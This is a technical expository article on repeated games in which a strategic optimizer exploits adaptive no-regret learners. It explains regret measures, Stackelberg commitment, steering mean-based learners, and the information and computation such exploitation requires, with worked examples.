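# Exploiting adaptive learners: what it implies for capable AI agents facing weaker ones

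## Learners, regret and the advantage of committing first

Game theorists and computer scientists have long studied repeated interactions in which one party, the *learner*, adjusts its behaviour from past results by a fixed rule. The learner does more of what has worked so far, without planning against the other side. The *optimizer* knows or infers the learner's rule and plans its whole sequence of moves around it. Learners are common in online markets. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the examples of sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads, who use algorithms to make their decisions, and of marketplaces that offer such algorithms to their participants as a product. What can a capable agent gain when it meets a learner whose rule it can predict, and who loses as a result?

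### A small repeated game

The usual setting is a game with two players and a payoff matrix. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column at the same moment, and the cell where they meet gives the payoff of each. In a repeated game they play the same matrix for many rounds and add up what they earn. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this one, with the row player's payoff first:

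| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player may choose a single action or use a *mixed strategy*, which means drawing an action at random with fixed probabilities. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other player's strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

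The row player earns one unit more from Up than from Down, whichever column the other player chooses. A column player who sees this expects Up and chooses Left, so (Up, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium, and each player earns 1. The cell (Down, Right) would give the row player 2 without lowering the column player's payoff, but the players cannot reach it by choosing simultaneously, because once the column player settles on Right, the row player does better by switching to Up and earning 3.

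### Two ways to measure regret

A learner does not reason like this. It may not know the matrix at all, and it has no theory of the other player. Theorists therefore judge it by its record. Write $a_t$ for the optimizer's action in round $t$, $b_t$ for the learner's, and $u_L(a,b)$ for the learner's payoff. After $T$ rounds the learner's *external regret* is

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t,b)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t,b_t),$$

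that is, how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average external regret per round goes to zero as play goes on. The name is a little generous, since the total may keep growing so long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

A learner is compared with one unchanging action because no learner can be guaranteed to come close to the best choice in every round. Blum and Mansour show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that an adversary can always put the good payoff on the action the learner is least likely to pick. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner then falls short by at least $T(1-1/N)$ over $T$ rounds.

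There is a stricter standard that learners can still meet. *Swap regret* is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with the best substitute for those rounds:

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a substitute (possibly the same action) to every action. Blum and Mansour's illustration is an investor who looks back and finds that every purchase of IBM should have been a purchase of Microsoft. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing everything with one action is among the substitutions that $\pi$ allows.

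The two can differ within five rounds. Suppose a learner has actions A, B and C, and the table shows the payoff each would have given in each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Learner's choice | A | A | B | B | B | |
| Learner's payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The learner earned 3. Playing C throughout would also have earned 3, and playing only A or only B would have earned less, so external regret is zero. But in the three rounds where the learner chose B, it earned 1, and C would have earned 3. Keeping A and replacing B with C raises the total to 5, so swap regret is 2. External regret doesn't reflect this loss because it compares only totals, and the good early rounds offset the bad later ones.

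Such a record needs at least three actions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) points out that with two actions, the only substitutions that change anything are "always the first", "always the second" and exchanging the two, and that the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets. If neither of those is positive, the exchange cannot help either. A no-regret learner with two actions therefore automatically has vanishing swap regret.

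### Rules that learn from totals

The obvious rule, playing whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, fails badly against a hostile sequence. In Hartline's example, two actions take turns giving a payoff, timed so that the rule always picks the one about to give nothing. The rule earns zero, while either action alone would have earned about half a unit per round. Every rule without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent who can compute the next choice can make it fail.

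The *multiplicative weights* rule adds the randomness. Each action starts with a weight of 1, and after every round the learner multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action gave, or would have given, in that round. It then draws its next action with probability proportional to the weights. With $k$ actions, payoffs between 0 and $h$, and a learning rate suited to the number of rounds $T$, Hartline bounds the expected regret per round by $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. For three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02.

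A learner can achieve low swap regret by combining existing no-regret rules, though this takes more computation. Blum and Mansour run one copy of a no-regret rule for each of the $N$ actions and combine the copies' recommendations so that each copy is evaluated on the rounds in which its action was played. The swap regret of the combined rule is at most $N$ times the external regret of a single copy.

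Multiplicative weights is a *mean-based learner*, a type that matters a great deal for exploitation. Such a learner almost always plays an action whose cumulative payoff is at or near the best so far. In Deng and colleagues' definition, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Several standard no-regret rules are mean-based, including one for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took. The failed rule of always playing the action with the highest total is also mean-based, so being mean-based does not guarantee no regret.

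A mean-based learner gives a payoff from the first round the same weight as one from a recent round. Anyone who keeps the same running total of payoffs for each action can predict the learner's next move almost completely, and the optimizer's own moves change those totals.

### Why no-regret rules became standard

Despite this, such rules became popular because they require so little of the player. The textbook advice for *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, is to compute and play a minimax strategy, which secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent (the *value* of the game). Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, described practical problems with this advice. The player may not know the matrix, or the matrix may be too large for the computation, or the opponent may not be trying to hurt the player,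 in which case a minimax player misses easy gains. A player using multiplicative weights needs no model of the opponent and still does nearly as well as the value, or better if the opponent's play allows it.

Blum and Mansour show that the guarantee holds for any rule with low external regret. Against any fixed frequencies of the opponent's actions, the learner has some action that earns at least the value of the game on average. This includes the frequencies the opponent actually played, so the best single action in hindsight would have earned at least that much. The learner's average payoff falls short of that action's average by no more than its regret per round.

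Economists have another reason to study these rules, because it is hard to defend predicting that real algorithms will play a Nash equilibrium. Under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find one in every two-player game in reasonable time. Hartline treats no regret as a kind of lower bound on rationality, because a fully rational best responder also satisfies it and simple programs can achieve it.

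The guarantee is weaker when the game is not zero-sum. The same argument still works using only the learner's own payoffs, but it guarantees only what the learner can secure in the worst case. In Conitzer's matrix, the column player can secure 0.5 a round by mixing Left and Right evenly, so a no-regret learner playing column can count on 0.5 a round in the long run, compared with the 1 it gets at the Nash equilibrium.

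### Committing first

Now suppose the row player commits to a strategy before the column player moves, and the column player sees it. If the row player commits to Down, the column player answers Right, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. The row player can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy that plays Up with probability $p$. The column player then earns $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so Right is a best response as long as $p$ is at most one half. When the column player plays Right, the row player earns $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The row player then gets 2.5 and the column player gets 0.5.

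That 2.5 is the game's *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the learner best responds:

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b \in BR(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b),$$

with $\alpha$ the optimizer's mixed strategy, $u_O$ its payoff and $BR(\alpha)$ the learner's best responses. The second maximum breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. This matters less than it may seem to: at exactly one half the column player is indifferent, but a commitment to Up with probability 0.49 gives it a strict reason to play Right and still earns the row player 2.49.

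von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the party who commits never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. No such promise holds for the follower. Here the commitment to Down leaves the column player where it was, and the even mixture halves its payoff and pushes it down to the worst case it could have secured alone. In zero-sum games committing first brings nothing extra, since the best commitment is simply the minimax strategy.

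The commitment has to be binding. Conitzer notes that merely announcing Down would not work, because the row player would always want to switch back to Up for the extra unit, and the column player would expect this. The row player also cannot average more than 2 by tossing a coin in advance and openly committing to the result, because the column player sees which row came up.

Against a learner, playing the same strategy repeatedly can have the effect of a binding promise. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that an optimizer who plays its Stackelberg strategy every round secures the Stackelberg value in the long run against any low-regret learner, under mild conditions on the game. Suppose the row player uses Up in 45% of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, Left would have given the learner a total payoff of about 450, and Right about 550. A no-regret learner therefore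 drifts to Right, and the optimizer averages close to 2.45 per round while the learner averages about 0.55. As the share of Up approaches one half, the gap between the columns shrinks and the learner may take longer to find the better one.

A learner that has settled on Right in this way has no regret of either kind, yet it receives little more than half of what it would have received at the Nash equilibrium. Both measures compare the learner's payoff with what it could have obtained by playing differently against the optimizer's actual moves. Neither accounts for the possibility that the optimizer would have moved differently against a less accommodating learner. Low regret is evidence that a learner responds well to the moves it faces, which is easy to mistake for evidence that it is doing well overall.

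### Telling the advantages apart

A stronger party's earnings may come from exploiting the way the other side learns, from committing first, or simply from playing or bargaining better. The earnings alone are not enough to determine which.

Committing first works on a perfectly rational follower. The optimizer needs to know the follower's payoffs, not its learning rule, and can play the same mixture throughout. To exploit how a follower learns, the optimizer has to vary its play over time. It first builds up the learner's total payoff for one action, then changes its play while the learner still favors that action. Deng and colleagues prove that in some games this earns more than the Stackelberg value per round against a mean-based learner, but that it never does in the long run against a learner with vanishing swap regret. In machine learning, opponent-shaping algorithms seek similar influence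 by training a policy for its effect on how another agent learns.

A payoff above the Stackelberg value does not by itself prove that a player has manipulated a learner. Suppose the column player in Conitzer's game chooses Right every round, whatever the row player does. The row player plays Up and earns 3 a round, which is above the Stackelberg value of 2.5. The column player isn't learning, and neither player has committed to a strategy in advance. The row player earns more because the column player keeps making the same mistake.

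The weaker party's regret is a better clue to how the stronger party gained. The stubborn column player has an external regret of 1 per round. A follower who best responds to a commitment has neither external nor swap regret. When an optimizer gets more than its Stackelberg value by steering a no-regret learner, the learner has little external regret, but its swap regret does not fade, as in the five-round record. Where experimenters can rerun the game, they could also shuffle the order of the stronger party's moves, which should preserve gains from a fixed mixture but remove most gains from steering.

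Bargaining outcomes are harder to classify. A negotiator may do well by valuing the goods more accurately, or by holding to an offer until the other side's best response is to accept, which is a form of commitment. A single deal also has no sequence of rounds to shuffle. A lopsided settlement is therefore weak evidence of exploited learning unless the losing side carries lessons from one deal into the next.

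## How a planner steers a learner that follows past averages

Steering works because a learner that adds up the whole past reacts late when the other side changes its play. Deng and colleagues constructed a game, small enough to work through by hand, in which this delay is worth almost one unit per round to the optimizer.

### A game with three actions for the learner

The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff comes first in each cell.

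| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the original, Left's small payoff against Top depends on the learner's parameter $\gamma$. A fixed 0.01 has the same effect.) The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. It loses 2 whenever the learner plays Mid and gets 0 whenever the learner plays Left. But a learner that expects Bottom has no reason to choose Right, since Mid would earn it 1.

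If the optimizer commits to playing Top with probability $p$, the learner expects $1.01p - 1$ from Left, $1 - 2p$ from Mid and 0 from Right.

| Probability of Top | Learner's best response | Optimizer's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | Mid | −2 |
| 0.5 to about 0.99 | Right | $2 - 4p$, so at most 0 |
| above about 0.99 | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0 because the optimizer has to play Top at least half of the time to make Right acceptable to the learner, and its losses on Top then cancel its gains on Bottom.

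### A thousand rounds, step by step

The optimizer now plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500 against the simplest mean-based learner, which plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. This learner starts with Left and switches away from an action as soon as that action no longer has a clear lead.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) |
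|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 5 | 5, −500, 0 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −5 | 0, −495, 0 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 990 | 0 | −495, 0, 0 |

The optimizer earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, but they leave Mid's total at −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best reply, but its total needs another 500 rounds to return to zero. Left's lead of 5 disappears after five rounds. The learner then moves to Right, whose total has been zero all along, and stays there for 495 rounds while the optimizer collects 2 in each. Mid draws level with Right by the end of round 1,000, and the learner would move to Mid in round 1,001.

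The learner finishes with a total of 0. Its external regret is zero, because playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned 0 and playing Left would have earned −495. But its swap regret is large, because the optimizer played Bottom in all 495 rounds in which the learner chose Right, and playing Mid in those rounds would have earned 495. Mid's total for the whole game does not reflect this, because its losses in 500 rounds cancel its gains in 500 others.

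A learner that randomizes is harder to steer in such a short game. Suppose it uses multiplicative weights, and each unit of payoff raises an action's weight by about 5%. A lead of 5 is too small to make this learner play Left consistently in the first half, so it plays Right almost half of the time, and the optimizer loses 2 in each of those rounds. The same plan then earns about 430 in expectation, and less with a lower learning rate. Longer games favour the optimizer. Left's lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the learning rate that theory recommends shrinks only with the square root of that number, so the learner follows the leading action more closely. Over 100,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.5%, the plan earns about 0.74 per round, and this approaches 0.99 as the number of rounds grows.

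Deng and colleagues prove their theorem for this limit. The same schedule works against every mean-based learner, so the optimizer doesn't need to know which one it faces or even observe its actions.

### What steering costs the learner

The learner has a swap regret of 495, but its payoff suggests that it lost nothing. If the optimizer had committed to the even mixture of Top and Bottom, the learner would have responded with Right and earned 0, the same as it earned here. The optimizer could also get its Stackelberg value of 0 by always playing Top, but that would give the learner only 10 over the 1,000 rounds, which hardly changes the comparison. The optimizer's 990 came from a cell that is good for the optimizer and neutral for the learner, so it was not gained at the learner's expense.

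But swap regret is calculated with the optimizer's moves held fixed, and an optimizer that knew it faced a better rule would not have played Bottom 500 times in a row. Against a learner with no swap regret, it would have played something close to a Stackelberg commitment, and the learner would have earned between 0 and 10. In this game, then, a learner that resists manipulation lowers the optimizer's payoff by 990 but barely raises its own.

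That is specific to this game, and the learner can do worse in others. Hartline recounts a result of Braverman and colleagues in which a seller faces a buyer who uses a mean-based rule and whose value for the item varies from round to round. Suppose the item is worth 2 or 3 to the buyer with equal chance. The best fixed price is 2, which sells every time and gives the seller 2 per round and the buyer 0.5 on average. By varying the terms over time, the seller can extract nearly the whole average value of 2.5, leaving the buyer almost nothing.

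Steering can make a no-regret learner worse off than commitment would when commitment gives the learner more than the minimum it can guarantee itself. In the three-action game, the learner can guarantee itself only 0, by always playing Right, and the even Stackelberg mixture already holds it to 0. The buyer can also guarantee itself only 0, by never buying, but it would have kept 0.5 at the fixed price.

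### Steering as a control problem

Deng and colleagues turn the example into a general method. They treat the running totals that drive a mean-based learner's choices as its *state*. With $N$ actions, the state is a point in $N$-dimensional space. The space divides into $N$ regions, one for each action. In the region of action $b$, the total for $b$ is the largest and the learner plays $b$. Every move by the optimizer pushes the state in a known direction. The optimizer has to choose a path that starts at the origin, where all totals are zero, and earns as much as possible. This is a *control problem*, a problem in which present moves change the conditions for later ones.

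A plan is a list of steps $(\alpha_i, t_i)$, meaning that the optimizer plays the mixed strategy $\alpha_i$ for a fraction $t_i$ of the rounds. Step $i$ moves the state from $P_{i-1}$ to

$$P_i = P_{i-1} + t_i\,\bigl(u_L(\alpha_i,b_1),\dots,u_L(\alpha_i,b_N)\bigr).$$

If a step would cross from one region into another, the optimizer splits it at the border, so that each step $i$ lies in the region of a single action $b_{j_i}$. The plan's average payoff per round is then

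$$U = \sum_i t_i\,u_O(\alpha_i, b_{j_i}).$$

Let $U^*$ be the highest average that any path can approach. With a plan fixed in advance, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to $U^*$ against any mean-based learner if the game is long enough, but no fixed plan can guarantee more than $U^*$ against all of them. Near a border, a mean-based learner may choose any of the nearly tied actions, and a hostile one could choose the worst for the optimizer. A good plan therefore spends only a negligible share of its rounds there.

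Only differences between totals matter, so the three-action game can be drawn in a plane. Left's and Mid's totals serve as the coordinates because Right's total is always zero. A round of Top moves the state by $(0.01, -1)$ and a round of Bottom moves it by $(-1, 1)$. The plan above runs from $(0, 0)$ to $(5, -500)$, crosses into Right's region at $(0, -495)$ and ends at $(-495, 0)$, on the border with Mid. The even mixture instead moves the state by $(-0.495, 0)$ per round, along the border between Right and Mid, and never creates the deficit that the optimizer uses up in the plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) makes the general point that a profitable path may visit states that repeating a commitment would never reach.

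The picture also shows why no plan can do better in this game. While the learner plays Right, each round of Bottom earns the optimizer 2 and raises Mid's total by 1, and each round of Top loses it 2 and lowers Mid's total by 1. The optimizer therefore earns twice the net rise in Mid's total during those rounds, but the learner switches to Mid when that total reaches zero. To make room for the rise, the optimizer must first lower Mid's total while the learner plays Left, which earns nothing and lowers it by at most 1 per round. The optimizer thus spends half the game lowering the total and half collecting, and it averages 0.99 per round because a little time is lost at the crossing.

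Some general facts narrow the search for a good path. The optimizer can replace several steps within one region with a single averaged step that earns the same, so it only needs to change its play at borders. The regions are cones with their tips at the origin, so scaling every step's length by the same factor gives another valid path with the same average. This is why the schedule of half Top and half Bottom works for 1,000 rounds or a million. A path that returns to an earlier state, or to a scaled-up copy of it, can keep repeating. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan is always either a path of at most $N$ steps from the origin or a repeating path of at most $N$ steps.

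Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, instead track the state by counting how often the optimizer has played each of its actions, since these counts determine the learner's totals. For two actions, let $V[c_1, c_2]$ be the most that the optimizer can have earned after playing the first action $c_1$ times and the second $c_2$ times. The learner's reply in the last round depends only on the counts before that round. The optimizer can therefore compute each entry from the two entries with one round fewer, by adding the last round's payoff to each and keeping the larger total. It then traces the best schedule back through the finished table. For the three-action game over 1,000 rounds, the table has about half a million entries and is trivial to compute. The method becomes impractical as the number of optimizer actions grows. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis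 (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, asked whether an efficient method exists for all games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, under standard assumptions, none does, even for near-optimal plans.

How long should the preparation last? Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, gives an exact answer for a game with two actions on each side. The first row pays the optimizer nothing, but it pays the learner 1 for choosing the second column. The second row pays the learner nothing, and it pays the optimizer 1 if the learner chooses the second column. The optimizer trains the learner on the first row for a time $\tau$ and then harvests on the second. Against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights with learning rate $\eta$, it earns

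$$R(\tau) = (T-\tau)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\tau}}$$

over a game of length $T$. The first factor is the time left for harvesting, and the second is the probability with which the trained learner chooses the second column. If $\eta T$ is at most 2, the learner adapts so slowly that training isn't worth the time. At $\eta T = 4$ the optimizer should train for about a fifth of the game, and it then earns 0.55 per unit of time. No fixed mixture earns more than 0.5.

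The optimizer is steering the learner here, but not manipulating it in the sense of beating the Stackelberg value. That value is 1, because committing to the second row with a tiny probability of playing the first makes the second column the learner's strict best response. Steering only gets a slow learner to this response sooner than commitment eventually would. In short interactions, an optimizer may gain a good deal from timing without exceeding the Stackelberg value.

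### What the optimizer can always get, and what it cannot exceed

An optimizer that repeats the Stackelberg mixture gets roughly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. To prove this, Deng and colleagues shift the mixture slightly so that the desired response is strictly best for the learner. In the three-action game, playing Top 51% of the time breaks the tie between Mid and Right in favour of Right and lowers the optimizer's payoff by 0.04 per round.

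To ensure that such a tilt exists, the proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is *weakly dominated*. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer can play. Without this assumption, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the learner chooses Left or Right and the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom. Left always gives the optimizer 1 and the learner 0. Right always gives the optimizer 0, and it gives the learner 0 against Top and 1 against Bottom. If the optimizer commits to Top, the learner is indifferent, so the Stackelberg value is 1 because it breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. But no mixture of Top and Bottom makes Left strictly better for the learner, so a learner can play Right in every round with no regret, and the optimizer gets 0.

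The guarantee also assumes that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that without this knowledge, no optimizer can steer every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. The guarantee is also limited to one learner at a time. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer receives strictly less than the Stackelberg value defined by assuming that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium between themselves. No-regret learners need not reach such an equilibrium. The optimizer can still secure a different benchmark, which allows the learners' responses to be correlated.

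The Stackelberg value is also a ceiling in several important cases, up to an amount per round that vanishes as the game goes on. One case is a learner with no swap regret. Every action such a learner uses often must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner plays that action. Each of these groups of rounds then looks like a commitment followed by a best response, so the optimizer cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in any of them. The learner in the thousand-round example does have swap regret. When it played Right, the optimizer always played Bottom, to which the best response is Mid, and all of the optimizer's profit came from those rounds. When it played Left, the optimizer played Top about 99% of the time, to which Left is a best response, and the optimizer earned 0.

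The ceiling can take a long time to limit the optimizer, because the learner's small mistakes can give the optimizer large gains. Hartline describes a game in which the optimizer plays Up or Down and the learner plays Left or Right. Under Up, Left gives the optimizer 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the optimizer 0 and the learner a tiny $\epsilon$. Under Down, both get 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, but if the learner's swap regret is still $r$ per round, the optimizer may get as much as $r/\epsilon$ per round. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a learner that loses only 0.005 per round could be giving the optimizer 0.5.

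The same ceiling applies against every no-regret learner with only two actions, because such a learner also has vanishing swap regret. This is why the example needed a third column. Without Mid, Right would have been a best response to Bottom, and the optimizer could have obtained the same cell simply by committing to Bottom.

In constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, low external regret is enough to protect the learner, because it secures the learner nearly its own value of the game and leaves the optimizer little more than the optimizer's value. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis state that in finite games the optimizer's total gain above its value is at most the learner's total regret, whatever the optimizer does. The bound given earlier for multiplicative weights caps that gain at about 210 over 10,000 rounds. Planning adds little, because an optimizer that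 best responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round earns at least its value and falls short of the best possible plan by no more than the learner's regret.

The constant-sum ceiling does not cover a learner that always plays the action that has done best so far, because this is not a no-regret rule. Ahmadi and colleagues give an almost zero-sum example. The optimizer chooses between two actions, and the learner either guesses which one, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or opts out for a tiny positive payoff. The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer alternates between its two actions, the learner opts out in one round and guesses wrong in the next, so the optimizer earns 1 every second round. The learner would have lost nothing by always opting out, so its external regret grows by half a unit per round.

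In the same paper, Ahmadi and colleagues drew the payoffs of random games uniformly between −1 and 1 and computed how much the best sequence of moves earns beyond the Stackelberg value against a best-so-far learner, with 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was substantial in zero-sum games, where it rose with the number of actions, and low in general-sum games. They suggest that deception helps in competitive settings and adds little where the players could both do well. However, the large zero-sum bonus depends on the learner's next move being certain. Against a no-regret learner, by the theorem, that bonus would shrink towards zero per round as the game went on. A no-regret learner can be manipulable in the long run in general-sum games, but an optimizer gained little on average in the randomly drawn ones, even against a fully predictable opponent.

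## What the stronger party must know and compute before exploitation pays

An optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs needs little computation to find its Stackelberg strategy. For each of the learner's actions, it solves one small linear programme to find the most profitable mixture of its own actions to which that action is a best response. It then picks the best of these mixtures. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, if both players use no-swap-regret learning rules, at least one of them would earn more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are the main exception.

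Steering has to earn more than this less demanding alternative, and sometimes it can't. Brown and colleagues compute the most an optimizer could earn against any no-regret learner and construct a learner against which it earns that much. But that learner may use *dominated* actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the optimizer does. A mean-based learner almost never uses them. In one of their games, the maximum over all no-regret learners exceeds the Stackelberg value, but no plan earns more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner.

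### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

Zhang and colleagues prove their impossibility result with two games that look the same to the optimizer. The learner chooses Left or Right, and each cell lists the payoff from Left first.

| Optimizer plays | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff, game 1 | Learner's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

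(The original has a small $\epsilon$ in place of 0.1.) In game 1, Right is always better for the learner, so the optimizer's best option is to play Bottom and earn 0.1. In game 2, if the optimizer mixes Top and Bottom evenly, Left is a best response for the learner, and the Stackelberg value is 0.5.

Now suppose the learner plays Right in every round. To earn 0.1 in game 1, the optimizer must play Bottom almost always. In game 2 it sees the same behaviour, so it also plays Bottom and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner has no regret, because Right is the best response to Bottom. Briefly playing Top need not reveal whether the learner would ever move to Left. External regret compares totals over the whole game, so the learner can keep playing Right during any test that takes up a vanishing share of the rounds. If the optimizer departs from Bottom for too long, the learner switches to a standard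 no-regret rule, which keeps its regret low against every opponent.

The proof tailors this learner to the optimizer's algorithm, so the learner is hardly naive. Even so, if the optimizer plays Top in 51% of rounds in this example, it earns about 0.49 per round in game 2 and about 0.05 in game 1. It then falls short by at most about 0.05 in either game. The theorem shows that no optimizer can reach the Stackelberg value in every game against every no-regret learner, which is a demanding standard.

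With a reasonably accurate estimate of the learner's payoffs, the optimizer can steer the learner again. It needs to know only the payoff differences between the learner's actions, up to a common scale, because these determine the learner's best responses. To allow for errors, it should stay a distance $d$ inside the region where the learner prefers the desired action. This margin reduces the optimizer's payoff by about $d$ per round, but a smaller margin lets the learner choose the wrong action more often. A learner whose total regret is at most $f(T)$ can spend about $f(T)/d$ rounds on that action. Choosing $d$ to balance these two losses gives a total shortfall of order $\sqrt{T f(T)}$, and Zhang and colleagues show that this rate is essentially optimal. For a learner with regret $\sqrt{T}$ over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is about 0.1 per round, up to a constant that depends on the game.

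The optimizer can obtain such an estimate by watching how the learner updates, if it knows the updating formula. For example, suppose the optimizer plays some row against a multiplicative-weights learner with a learning rate of 0.1, and the learner's probabilities for two actions move from 50:50 to 52:48. The ratio of the weights has grown by a factor of about 1.083. Dividing the logarithm of that factor, 0.08, by the learning rate shows that the first action's payoff to the learner against that row is 0.8 higher than the second's. The optimizer can recover all the payoff differences by trying every row, and if the updates are noisy, it can repeat each row and average the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for a family of rules called *stochastic mirror ascent*, provided that the optimizer knows the step sizes and the other details of the formula. Their optimizer observes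 the learner's probabilities, and one that saw only the actions drawn from them would need many more rounds.

When each player has only two actions, the optimizer needs to know only that the learner always shifts toward the better reply to the last move. The direction of each shift shows which reply is better, so the optimizer can use binary search to closely approximate the mixture of its own actions that makes the learner indifferent between replies. It is an open question whether a similar search works for learners with more than two actions.

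### The time it takes to find the best commitment

An optimizer that doesn't know the updating formula can still experiment. It plays one mixture until the learner settles on a best response, records the response, and moves to the next mixture. Brown and colleagues ask how many rounds this takes, for games in which every action that is ever a best response is one for a reasonable share of the optimizer's mixtures. (Otherwise merely finding the relevant mixtures can take exponentially many experiments.)

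The total time the optimizer needs for its experiments depends on how quickly the learner forgets. Some rules, such as online gradient descent, have low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. They respond soon after the optimizer starts playing a new mixture, so the total time grows only polynomially with the number of experiments. An ordinary no-regret learner may not respond until the new mixture outweighs all earlier play. If each experiment must last as long as all the earlier ones combined, the total time doubles with each experiment, and by the twentieth it is about half a million times the length of the first. The general bound on total time is exponential in the number of experiments.

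Brown and colleagues show that this delay is sometimes unavoidable. In their games, the learner has safety actions that hedge between several of the optimizer's actions and give the optimizer zero payoff. A learner using one mean-based rule keeps choosing safety actions until a single optimizer action dominates the full history of play, so the optimizer needs a number of rounds exponential in its number of actions to approach its Stackelberg value. In the same games, polynomially many rounds are enough against any learner with no swap regret. Such a learner can't stay on a safety action for long while the optimizer repeats one move, because playing the best response in those rounds would have given it a higher payoff.

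A mean-based learner's long memory therefore lets an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs steer it, but can also keep an uninformed optimizer from discovering those payoffs. The learner that resisted manipulation was easier to lead to the Stackelberg outcome. An optimizer that knows the updating formula and sees exact probabilities may avoid the exponential wait, because it can also learn from small shifts in probability.

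### Which planning problem is hard

An optimizer that knows both payoff tables, the learner's rule and its learning rate must still compute a good sequence of moves. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that this is hard when the learner uses multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm with running time polynomial in the number of rounds $T$ can always come within $cT$ of the best sequence's payoff, for some constant $c > 0$. Every fast algorithm therefore falls short by at least a fixed amount per round, on average, in some games, however long they last. The older result in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* covered only a learner that plays the best action so far, and it ruled out only fast algorithms whose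 total shortfall stays below a constant.

The proof starts from a version of the travelling-salesman problem in which any two cities are either 1 or 2 apart. The optimizer's actions in the constructed game correspond to the roads between cities, and a fast algorithm for near-optimal schedules would also give one for near-shortest tours. The hardness result for tours applies to finding one within about 0.2% of the shortest. The proof therefore gives a small constant $c$, and the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that captures most of the available gain.

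Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to every mean-based learner whose probabilities follow from past play by a fixed formula and whose parameter $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. They also make the optimizer's task easier by letting it use a different mixed strategy in every round and comparing it only with the best sequence of single actions. The problem stays hard even for an algorithm tailored to one known learning rule.

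The proof uses the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a network so that no two of them are linked. The optimizer first spends rounds preparing a point and then collects a payoff from it. Additional learner actions limit that payoff if the optimizer has prepared linked points. Computer scientists already know that it is hard to distinguish even networks whose largest such sets differ in size by a factor of 128, a much wider gap than in the tour problem.

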